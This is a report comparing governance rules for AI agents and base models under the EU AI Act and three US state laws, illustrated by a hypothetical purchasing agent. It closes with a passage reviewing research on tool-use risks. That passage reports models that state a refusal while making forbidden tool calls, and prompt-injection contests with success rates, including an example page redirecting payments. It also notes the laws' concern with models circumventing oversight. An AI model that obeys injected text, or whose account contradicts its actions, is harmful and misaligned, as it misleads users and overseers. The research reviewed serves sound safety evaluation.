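# Governance standards for AI agents compared with those for base models

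## What is the difference between a base model and a deployed agent?

An AI agent is software that receives information, chooses actions and carries them out through tools to pursue a goal. It is built around a general-purpose AI model, usually from one of a handful of large developers, which by itself only turns an input into an output. The rest of the agent is ordinary software and the access its owner grants it, such as to a mailbox, a browser, a customer database or a bank account. Governments and companies wrote most existing AI disclosure rules for models, and these rules have developers report how they trained the model, what it can do and how it scored in tests. Some of an agent's risks come from the added parts or from how the parts combine, and a report on the model may not cover them.

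US federal agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new name covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

### The model and the system around it

For governance purposes, a base model is the general-purpose AI model on which someone builds an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, calls a model "general-purpose" if it can handle a variety of tasks, such as summarising text and writing code. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training on enormous collections of data.

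Machine-learning engineers often use "base model" more narrowly, to mean a model that has been trained on a huge dataset but has not yet been through post-training. Post-training adjusts the model to follow instructions, answer in a useful form and refuse some requests. Hardly anybody builds a commercial agent on a model without it, so a base model in the governance sense has normally been through post-training. The distinction matters when reading test results because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

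An AI system is a model combined with other components. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives user interfaces and content filters as examples, so even a model with a plain chat window is a system. An agent is one kind of AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. NIST asked for comments only on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded chatbots that nobody has set up to act on their own.

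### An agent at work

Suppose a firm of thirty people makes fitted kitchens and has one software developer. The firm pays a large AI company for access to a model, and the developer builds a purchasing agent around it. The agent has an email account, a web browser and a payment tool that draws on the firm's bank account. It also has persistent memory, so it can store information in one session (supplier prices, delivery times, the office manager's preferences) and use it in later ones. It can exchange messages with the sales agents that some suppliers run. The office manager gives the agent instructions and must approve any payment above €500.

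The agent runs a loop between receiving the manager's request and replying. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the purchasing agent would work the same way. Suppose she asks for 400 soft-close hinges by Friday at the best available price.

1. The scaffold, the software around the model, assembles a prompt. This contains the standing instructions that the developer wrote, a list of the available tools with the format for calling each, any relevant entries from memory, and the manager's request.
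2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which returns an output. Engineers call this step inference.
3. The output is either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is only text in a fixed format: the name of a tool and the details to feed it, such as the browser and the address of a supplier's catalogue. The model does not open the page itself.
4. The scaffold runs the tool, if the agent's permissions allow it, and adds the result to the prompt.
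5. The longer prompt goes back to the model. The next output might be another search, an email asking about stock, or a payment of €340.
6. When an output contains no tool call, the loop stops and the manager reads a message that the hinges will arrive on Thursday.

Bolin notes that a single turn of this kind can contain hundreds of tool calls. The manager typed one sentence and received one sentence, and everything that affected other people happened in between. A coding agent's main output, too, is often the files it has changed on the user's machine, and its closing message serves as a record of that work.

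The prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces the accumulated record with a shorter one. Late in a long job, the model works from this shorter record, and the scaffold's design determines what it keeps.

Words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand throughout this literature. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses them to describe computational processes and does not attribute human-like intention to the software.

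### What the scaffold adds

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a fuller list of an agent's parts. Besides the model and its trained ability to plan, an agent has instructions, memory, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and with other agents. It usually also has logging, and controls such as limits on what it may see or change, guardrails that check its behaviour before or after it acts, and points where a human must give approval. For the kitchen firm's agent, the AI company supplied the model and the firm's developer chose or wrote nearly all the rest.

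Protecting one of these parts does not always protect the others. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks the tool can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user connects from elsewhere, typically through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Bolin leaves it to those tools to enforce their own guardrails. "Codex uses a sandbox" would therefore be a misleading description of an installation with six outside tools attached.

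The same model, with the same weights, can run in a chat window or in an agent that pays bills. Suppose it misreads an invoice and takes a settled €340 bill for an overdue one. In the chat window, the manager reads a wrong sentence and may or may not act on it. In the agent, the same mistake can lead to a tool call that pays the bill a second time.

Researchers have not settled the empirical question of how far a model's behaviour predicts an agent's. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) divides the difference between the two into inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and argues that an agent's conduct can be inferred from a model's answers only if behaviour stays constant across all four. The paper describes its case against that inference as preliminary, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) collects several experiments in which changing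 the scaffold changed measured safety.

### Which systems count as agents

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at three points and then files an expense claim might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. An international vocabulary standard, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), is looser than either. It defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which could be read broadly enough to include a thermostat. IMDA sees "no consensus" on a definition, and the European Commission,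 in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says that the term has no legal definition in the EU and that people use it inconsistently.

The vagueness causes problems for users as well as lawyers. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it might go in carrying them out.

Staufer and colleagues got round the problem by declining to define the word. They drew four criteria from earlier work, gave most of them a practical test, and admitted to the Index only systems that met all four:

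- **Autonomy.** The system can do most of a task without continuous input, although it may still rely on a person for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity.** It can break a high-level objective into steps. In practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, from a request that does not spell out each step.
- **Interaction with an environment.** It can change things outside the conversation, which in practice means write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
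- **Generality.** It can cope with under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks, beyond a single narrow function.

The purchasing agent meets the first three easily. It probably meets the fourth, since comparing suppliers, writing to them and paying them are different tasks. It would still not appear in the Index, which covers only general-purpose products open to the public. The thresholds, such as three tool calls, are conventions that Staufer and colleagues adopted to choose what to study. A legislator who used the same number to decide who carries legal duties would need a better reason.

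### How much the agent does alone

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and both the Index and IMDA draw on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. To separate autonomy from capability, it uses the example of an agent asked to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and changes only the user's role while keeping the model, tools and request the same. The purchasing agent can be analyzed in the same way.

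| Level | The user is | The purchasing agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The manager runs the purchase. The agent suggests search terms or drafts an email when she asks. |
| 2 | a collaborator | They share the plan and divide the work. She can edit the plan and take over any task midway. |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and carries out the purchase, and asks her which suppliers she trusts. She can pause it and request changes. |
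| 4 | an approver | The agent works alone until it meets a login page, a failure or a payment that needs her consent. |
| 5 | an observer | The agent buys what it judges necessary. She can read the logs and switch it off. |

The firm's agent is at level 4 because of its €500 rule, but it handles a €340 order much as a level 5 agent would. Commercial products can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chatbot conversation at level 1 but found web actions at level 4 in the same chat interface, so a user may not anticipate which request will trigger real transactions.

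An agent's autonomy is separate from how much it can do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can reach only a calculator, which makes it very autonomous and nearly harmless. IMDA calls the other dimension "action-space", meaning the actions an agent can take through its tools and its permissions on them. The kitchen firm could reduce its agent's autonomy by lowering the €500 limit, or shrink its action-space by removing the payment tool and having the agent prepare orders for the manager to pay.

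An agent's level is a weak guide to its danger when read alone. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that needs a single click of approval to do so. The two have different levels but similar risks. They also list rubber-stamping, where a bored user approves everything, as an open problem at level 4. They propose measuring an agent's level by giving it a standby helper and finding the least help it needs to pass a set of tasks. So far they have only outlined this procedure and have no results, so for now a level describes what the designer intended.

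### The parties and their documents

At least five parties have a stake in an agent. The model developer trains the model. The agent builder writes the scaffold and selects the tools. The deploying firm puts the agent to work. The user gives it requests and, in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, may itself be another agent. Outsiders, such as a supplier's clerk who answers the agent's emails or the operator of a website it reads, never chose to deal with it. NIST asked how agent developers manage dealings with humans who are not using the system and with other agents. EU law has its own categories, "provider" and "deployer", for some of these parties.

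One company can hold several of the roles. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells business software, offers Breeze agents that run on OpenAI's models and that customers configure from templates. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully control or see the other's contribution. The kitchen firm is both agent builder and deploying firm. It cannot inspect the model, and the company that trained the model does not know about the €500 limit.

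Developers publish information about their systems in documents called cards. A model card describes a model's capabilities, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards in place. A system card covers a product that contains the model, although companies use the labels loosely and a "system card" may deal mostly with the model. Only four of the 30 agents in the Index had an agent-specific system card, which describes tests of the agent with its tools connected. The Index also contains what Staufer and colleagues call agent cards, which outsiders compiled from public information. Each agent card has 45 entries on matters such as memory, approval requirements and emergency stops.

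The kitchen firm can download the model card for the model it uses. That card was finished before the purchasing agent existed, so it cannot describe the agent's mailbox, memory or payment tool. The agent will not have a card unless the firm writes one.

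## What do the rules for models require, and how do they treat agents?

The EU and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require disclosures from the companies that train the models used in agents. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explained in November 2026 that US federal measures remain voluntary. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require audits or tests before release.

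### Which models and companies the rules cover

All four regimes treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. Training adjusts the model's weights through a vast number of small calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate the total before training begins, so they can usually tell in advance whether a law will apply.

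The EU AI Act sets basic duties for providers of all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and heavier duties for providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk". A model counts as GPAI if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and the Act sets no computation threshold for this. Systemic risk is risk tied to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes it once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on the heavier duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon stop identifying the right models.

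The three states set the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not to any of the three state laws. A company that trains a model above the state threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. New York's legislature first defined large developers by computation, then amended the law to use California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

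The state count includes computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. It excludes the scaffold and any computation at the time of use. A company could take a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, give it better tools and let it work ten times longer on each task, and the model would still fall outside all three acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* named extra computation at the time of use as a growing source of capability gains, so the omission matters more than it would have a few years ago.

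The state entries in the table follow the enacted texts of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The California text is a copy from AGORA, a policy archive.

| Regime | Trigger | Who is bound | What they must publish or file | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
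| EU AI Act, all GPAI models | A general-purpose model on the EU market | The model's provider | A public summary of training content; technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, on request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or designation | The model's provider | In addition, evaluations, risk assessments, and incident and cybersecurity records, mainly for the regulator | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
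| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue | A transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; from large developers, also risk summaries and a safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, with the framework "in detail"; from large developers, also a disclosure statement every two years | From 1 January 2027 |
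| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California; from large developers, also a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Act from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### What the documents contain

The EU Act states its duties briefly, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail. The Code is not legally binding. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance until European standards replace it. A provider that signs the Code completes a standard form on each model's licence, technical specifications, uses, training data, computation and energy consumption. It keeps the form for at least ten years and provides it on request to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises GPAI models) or to businesses building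 on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exemption for free, open-source models without systemic risk. Providers may publish the form but do not have to.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against attack, and report serious incidents. The scope of the reporting duty is uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Here too, the information is mainly for the regulator. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered model safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according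 to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions.

The state laws produce more public documentation, though some of it contains little detail. A frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card or system card that contains this information satisfies this requirement.

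Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also comply with the framework, and in California a large developer that doesn't faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

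The Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the company must have no financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, where it has deviated, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act requires the auditor to examine the company's conduct but not to test the model.

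Under the Illinois act, the duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The provision on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it seems to apply from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. Large developers would then have to include risk summaries in their reports a year before they must have the framework on which those summaries depend.

### Tests with tools under the EU Code

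The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers them subject to both the Act's rules for GPAI models and its rules for AI systems. The rules for models take autonomy and tool use into account in two places.

One place where a model's autonomy matters is the decision to designate it as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and point (e) includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says that such factors can be decisive. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations could therefore face the heavier duties because it works unusually well without supervision. The designation would still apply to the model, not to the purchasing agent.

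The other is the Code's chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) confines the chapter to models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems. It then qualifies the exclusion: the provider's assessment should take in, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the architecture of the surrounding system, the other software involved and the computing resources available when the model runs. The Commission lists several passages of the chapter as covering agentic use, and they vary a good deal in how much they demand:

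- Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities to consider when identifying risks, including operating autonomously and planning over long periods.
- Appendix 1.3.3 lists circumstances to consider, including access to tools, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI models and systems.
- Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards. One is techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways of identifying models and monitoring incidents.
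- Appendix 3.2 says how a provider must carry out its tests.

A provider could satisfy the two Appendix 1.3 lists with careful analysis on paper, and Measure 5.1 lets it choose something else from a list of options. Appendix 3.2 goes further because it concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a chat window may pass it with a command line, a notepad and fifty attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), providers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, keep the risk of underestimating the model low, and match both the abilities of people who might misuse it and the context in which they expect customers to use it. The examples of how to do this include scaffolding and tools.

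The Code therefore requires more than an estimate of raw capability. A provider that sells a model for use in agents but tests it only as a chatbot has not matched the expected context of use. However, the provider builds or picks the test scaffold, and the test is meant to measure systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. It does not have to cover ordinary errors, such as an agent paying an invoice twice. A provider can foresee that customers will connect its model to email and payments, and can build a stand-in for such an agent, but it cannot know which outside tools a particular customer will attach or what standing instructions that customer will give.

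The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a provider can skip this if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. If *Safety Under Scaffolding* is right that changing the scaffold can alter measured safety, two models with similar scores as chatbots may not be similarly safe as agents, and an evaluator who accepts the comparison should know which scaffold produced the scores.

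The European Commission calls its thinking on how to regulate agents preliminary. The AI Office has called for tenders that include technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, which suggests that it does not consider the testing methods settled.

### Agents in the state laws

The duties in the three state acts do not mention agents, tools, scaffolds or memory. California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based "system" with varying autonomy, which could describe a whole agent. But the rest of both acts suggests a narrower meaning, because they classify a model as a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and a scaffold involves no training.

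These acts address agents through their definition of harm. All three define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

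A model that can only chat cannot steal anything, so to assess the risk of unsupervised theft, a developer has to assume that the model has some tools and permissions and no supervisor, which makes it an agent. Whether oversight is "meaningful" also depends on the agent's setup. The same model might draft payments for a clerk to read in one setup and send them unchecked in another.

The acts nevertheless leave the method of testing to the developer. A framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the acts have no equivalent of the EU Code's rule on matching the expected context of use. A company that tested its model without tools and drew conclusions about agents from the results could still meet the requirement by describing that approach. New York requires a description "in detail", which may lead companies to disclose more about test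 conditions, but the act does not specify how much detail is enough.

Testing with tools can also become compulsory indirectly. The framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so if there were a recognised standard for testing agents, the company would at least have to explain how it dealt with it. If a company writes in its framework that it tests models with tools connected, it must do so, and in Illinois the auditor can check whether it did. However, a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to meet.

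The acts come closest to addressing real agents in their rules on a developer's own use of its models. Frameworks must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company running thousands of coding agents on its own servers would have to consider them here. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws.

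Two phrases in the acts could cause disputes over agents. The first excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. If a model requests one transfer and a bug in the payment tool sends it a thousand times, the fault seems to be the tool's. If the model misreads an invoice and the tool pays it as instructed, the model has contributed to the harm. Many agent failures will involve both kinds of fault, such as when a model retries a payment because a tool returned a confusing error message, and the acts do not define how much contribution is "material".

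The other is "substantially modified". A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The acts leave the criteria to the company's framework, so whether a company has substantially modified last year's model by selling it with a browser and a payment tool, with its weights unchanged, depends on that framework. On a narrow reading, a developer could launch an agent with wide powers without publishing a new report. It would still have to manage catastrophic risks from the product under its framework, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's use and deployment as well as its development.

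There is a case for leaving this much to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and empowers government to verify their claims. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument has some force for agents in particular, since a 2025 statute that prescribed a test scaffold would probably be outdated by now.

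The argument works only if the disclosures contain the evidence that later rules will need. Even an honest risk summary gives a regulator little basis for judging how the model would behave in an agent if it omits the tools, the permissions and the time allowed per task. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and they want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York's new AI office has explicit power to consider additional reporting requirements, so it might ask for test conditions without new legislation. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model", but it is not similarly required to review what transparency reports contain.

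### The purchasing agent in these reports

If the model behind the kitchen firm's agent took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer earns well over $500 million a year and sells in both the EU and the United States, every regime in the table applies to the developer. A reader of all the resulting documents would find the following.

| Fact about the purchasing agent | What the model-level documents would contain |
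|---|---|
| The model it runs on | Release date, languages, output types, and summaries of catastrophic-risk tests |
| Its job of buying supplies | At most a general line on intended uses or restrictions |
| Its mailbox, browser and payment tool | Nothing; the developer may have tested the model with comparable tools |
| Supplier prices and preferences in its memory | Nothing |
| Its messages to suppliers' sales agents | Nothing; the EU Code lists interaction between AI systems as a source of risk to consider |
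| The €500 approval rule | Nothing |
| The firm that runs it | Nothing |

The firm itself does not have to report under the state acts. It is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model. Revenue above $500 million would not make it one, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained such a model. Fine-tuning the model on the firm's own order history would not change this in California or New York, because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, computation on the scale of the threshold.

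New York and Illinois both set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a disclosure statement on file. The penalty should apply only to large frontier developers, because only they have to file the statement. But neither act defines "large frontier model," so the provision, read alone, might also cover a business that merely runs an agent.

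If the agent pays a settled €340 bill a second time, the loss is also millions of times smaller than the damage that counts as catastrophic. A faulty agent could lose somebody a month's takings, and there would have been no reason to cover that possibility in any of these reports.

EU law gives the firm some rights against the model's provider. As a business that builds on a GPAI model, the firm can ask for the model's documentation, which might help its developer learn what the model was meant for and where it tends to fail. It can also complain to the AI Office if it believes the provider has broken the rules, for instance by withholding technical information. But the model-level rules do not require the firm to tell the provider, or anyone else, about the payment tool. The firm could raise the approval limit to €50,000 without making the provider's documents out of date. Tam advises businesses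 that use these models to restrict their systems' permissions and set up a way to suspend autonomous functions. This is sensible advice for the kitchen firm, but no rule in the table requires the firm to follow it.

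## What risks does tool use add that tests of the model can miss?

In most safety tests of a model, an evaluator types a harmful request and scores the reply, and the test ends there. An agent's reply may be a tool call, which the scaffold then runs. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on what they read, while agents can cause it directly. In the kitchen firm example, the agent pays a settled €340 bill again before the manager has seen anything.

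### The tools agents use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracked 177,436 tools that developers published for agents in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 (*How are AI Agents used?*). Early on, most of the tools read files or queried data. The share of monthly downloads that went to tools that act on outside systems rose from 24% to 65% over sixteen months, mainly because of browser automation and software that operates a whole computer. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency payments, which may be impossible to reverse.

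Downloads are a rough measure of use, and AISI could not count tools that companies build privately. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the typical agent in this data edits code rather than making purchases. The trend is still fairly clear. General-purpose tools for open environments such as the web grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can take actions.

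### How small error rates add up

An agent takes many steps, so small chances of error add up. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A test that scored single answers would give this agent 99%, even though it would make at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step jobs.

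Independence means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, but real errors often cluster. Suppose the purchasing agent does 100 jobs of 50 steps each and gets 50 of the 5,000 steps wrong, for a single-step score of 99%. At that score, about 60 jobs are error-free if the errors fall at random, but 99 are error-free if all the errors fall in one job, perhaps because one supplier's catalogue has a strange layout.

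Agents can also recover from some mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, published by AISI in December 2026, in which models attacked a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, and its median run lasted 42.6 hours. Hardly any run that long could have succeeded if a single mistake had ended it, and AISI observed the models repairing their own tools during the test. However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a network misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended. The formula therefore fits best where a step cannot be undone, as when the purchasing agent sends an email, and less well where the agent can try again, as after a failed search.

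### Refusals in chat and refusals with tools

A chat test can miss an agent that refuses a harmful request in words but carries it out anyway. The 2024 benchmark AgentHarm scored agents on how often they refused harmful tasks and how much of the harm they completed, but it did not report how often agents refused a task in words and still carried it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) counted those cases.

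In one study, researchers gave six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools for work in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Most of the requests tried to get the model to misuse the tools, for example by retrieving patient records without authorisation. Fixed rules, not an AI judge, determined whether a tool call was forbidden. Across 17,420 runs, all six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. In one example, the model queried the clinical data while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols. Standing instructions to check authorisation before every call helped, but 219 such cases remained.

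Rewording those standing instructions, from the most cautious version to the one that encouraged tool use, changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. The deploying firm or agent builder often writes these instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so removing the block would remove the protection.

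Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compare chat with tool use more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests in three matched versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and tools plus pressure to comply. Among the requests that a model refused in plain chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available without added pressure ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The share for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was 23%.

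Command R mostly avoided harm by not using its tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A regulator who saw only its low figure of 10% might mistake this for good judgement.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about today's agents. All five models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and well behind the leading ones. Unlike the chat versions of the requests, the tool versions named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference. But the test scaffold had no memory or planning software, so the difference appeared with very little added to the model.

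Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular pattern of this activity, and in four of the five models the pattern was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. What these models had learned about refusing from chat training only partly governed their choice of action.

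Two other experiments support this. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came in the same turn as a genuine refusal. In a small pilot, extra training on written refusals reduced harmful calls in some models, so the problem may be partly fixable, although one model also became less willing to make harmless calls. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, some of them proprietary, and found more failures to refuse with tools on all three benchmarks. The harmful request seemed to become less prominent as tool results accumulated in the prompt. Repeating the request just before the final answer, which is a change to the scaffold, restored some of the lost refusals.

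### Outside text as instruction

The purchasing agent has to read text by strangers: catalogue pages, suppliers' emails, invoices. The scaffold adds this text to the prompt that already holds the developer's instructions and the manager's request, and the model processes all of it as one sequence. It has no fully reliable way to tell a supplier's sentence, which is only information, from the manager's, which is an order. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly follows an instruction in such material. A supplier's web page might contain a line telling purchasing agents that payments now go to a different account. A test in which the evaluator types every word cannot reveal this weakness. (If the agent saves the line to memory, it may affect later sessions too.)

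AgentDojo, another benchmark from 2024, measured such attacks on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers have since used public contests, where attackers can adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid this from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

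Even low rates like these matter because an agent may read hundreds of pages in a week. If each page had a 1% chance of a successful injection, the chance of at least one over 100 pages would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, again assuming independence. That 1% is a rate *per page*, whereas the contest measured success *per attack*, and most web pages contain no attack. The table separates the two quantities, using the contest's lowest and highest rates.

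| Pages that contain an attack | Success rate per attack | Chance of at least one success in 100 pages |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.5% | 39% |
| All of them | 1% | 63% |
| All of them | 8.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5% | 8% |

So the agent's risk depends at least as much on what it reads as on which model it runs. An agent that opens only the catalogues of five known suppliers is in the lower half of the table unless someone hacks one of the suppliers' websites. An agent that reads unsolicited email could be much higher up. The contest could not measure how common attacks are in the material agents ordinarily read, and the model's developer cannot know what each customer's agent will read.

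Independence is doubtful here as well. Some attack strategies in the contest worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 target behaviours, so an attacker can put a successful text on many pages. Attackers can also keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On a subset of those tests, a single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure came close to 100% for most models. Some newer models resisted far better in the 2026 contest, but a single-attempt rate will still understate the risk from somebody who can send the agent ten emails.

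### Harmless permissions in combination

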